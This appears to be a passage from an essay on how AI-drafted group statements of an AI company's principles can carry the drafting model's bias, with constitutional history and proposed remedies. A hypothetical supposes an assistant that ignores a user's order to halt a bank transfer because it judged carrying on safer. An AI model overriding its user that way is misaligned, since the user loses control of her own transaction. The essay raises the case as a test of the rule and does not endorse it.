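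Most of the AI systems' lead over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A Habermas Machine session produces eight drafts of about 126 words, or roughly 1,000 words per question, compared with some 1,900 from the unrestricted chatbot and 330 from the restricted one. The drafts repeat one another and can't respond to participants, and the machine wasn't instructed to persuade, so their effect is probably much smaller. A drafter that explained and defended its drafts in conversation would be much closer to the chatbot in these experiments.

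An AI's influence can also reach people who never took part. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations on real data to show that bias in AI tools that mediate online communication can grow as users influence one another.

### Human framers and circles that correct themselves

Human drafters have also been accused of presupposition. State legislatures appointed the delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 under the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to approve an amendment. Instead of amending the Articles, the delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. The Articles did not allow this, and the new constitution could not authorise itself. Every procedure has a starting point that it did not approve, and if that were enough to discredit the result,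 every constitution would be discredited.

The claim is still useful in a limited way, because it shows that a group statement can't be the whole justification for an AI system's values. The company also has to give reasons that someone who distrusts the drafter could accept, much as Dworkin thought the poker player should argue from fairness rather than from an agreement nobody had made.

Rawls gave the best-known defence of a kind of circular reasoning in ethics. In *A Theory of Justice*, he described people who go back and forth between general principles and their judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Nothing outside the process confirms the result, but the process can correct itself because people can reject a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement. For example, they would reject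 a principle that permitted slavery.

The five participants could treat the stopping rule this way by considering a user who tells the assistant to stop a bank transfer halfway through because she has realised the payee is a fraudster. If the rule lets the assistant carry on when the assistant has calculated that a half-finished transfer would be harmful, they would have good reason to rewrite it.

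Judgements about cases can check a principle only if they are partly independent of it. In the AI version, participants judge after reading the model's drafts, and the predictor's guesses replace most of their judgements. If the model also writes the test cases, little remains that could contradict it.

The American precedent shows that a circular process can correct itself, though it may take a long time. Critics who objected that the Constitution lacked guarantees of rights won ten amendments by 1791. Women, who had almost no part in ratifying the original text, did not win an amendment barring states from denying them the vote until 1920. Legislatures elected mostly by men ratified it, so the correction came from within the process, but only after decades of campaigning by people the rules had shut out.

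### Remedies

Using several drafters from different companies helps less if they tend to omit the same options. Suppose that each of three models omits a given option a fifth of the time. If they do so independently, all three will omit it in fewer than one consultation in a hundred. If they always omit it together, for a shared reason such as similar training data, all three will omit it in one consultation in five. Nobody can tell which case applies without comparing the models' drafts. Somebody also has to decide how many drafts each model contributes, which again means choosing a statement distribution. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper raises the possibility of AI critics that help people find flaws in a group statement. A critic from a different company would be more useful than one built on the same model as the drafter, though it might still miss some of the same flaws.

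Human-written options break the link more cleanly. Dee could put "always stop" on the ballot herself. Her text would have to skip the simulated vote, where the predictor might eliminate it, and go straight to the real one. It would also compete against fluent machine prose, which participants in the 2022 experiments usually preferred to one another's paragraphs. If she polished her text with a model, she would bring back the model's influence. People who write well or have more time would submit most of the options, so this remedy replaces part of the model's bias with a human one, and it doesn't address the choice of questions.

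An organiser could also publish the instructions given to the drafter and everything it wrote, including the texts that the simulated election eliminated. Outsiders could then count how often each position appeared. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shows why the instructions are worth seeing. It audited a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts, found that explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and traced the lean to one component of X's prompt. But if the published texts showed that a drafter wrote the exception 70 per cent of the time, they would not show what the right figure was. The failed warnings suggest that publication also does not protect participants while they are reading.

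If participants may reject every draft, the company can't claim their agreement to a text they dislike. The American ratifying conventions had this protection. It works against plainly bad drafts but helps little against slightly slanted ones, since the five may find the rule with the exception acceptable while liking "always stop" better. If rejection leaves the company's existing rule in force, and that rule gives the assistant even more freedom, Dee may have to vote for a draft she dislikes. The organiser would need to announce in advance which rule applies if every draft is rejected, and preferably choose one that favours neither the drafter nor the company.

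Periodic renewal addresses drift more directly than the other remedies. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 they declined. An AI company could let its public principles lapse after two or three years unless a new random sample of people approved them. The drafter would need to be untrained on the expiring text, or the renewal would be circular too.

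The company could begin each renewal by collecting people's opinions before they see a draft, and keep these as a fixed record. Drafts that moved steadily further from the opinions collected at the start would be a sign of drift. If the opinions themselves moved towards the previous text, the cause would be harder to find. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, or the company's assistant may have influenced them, since after a few renewals most of them would have been talking to it for years.
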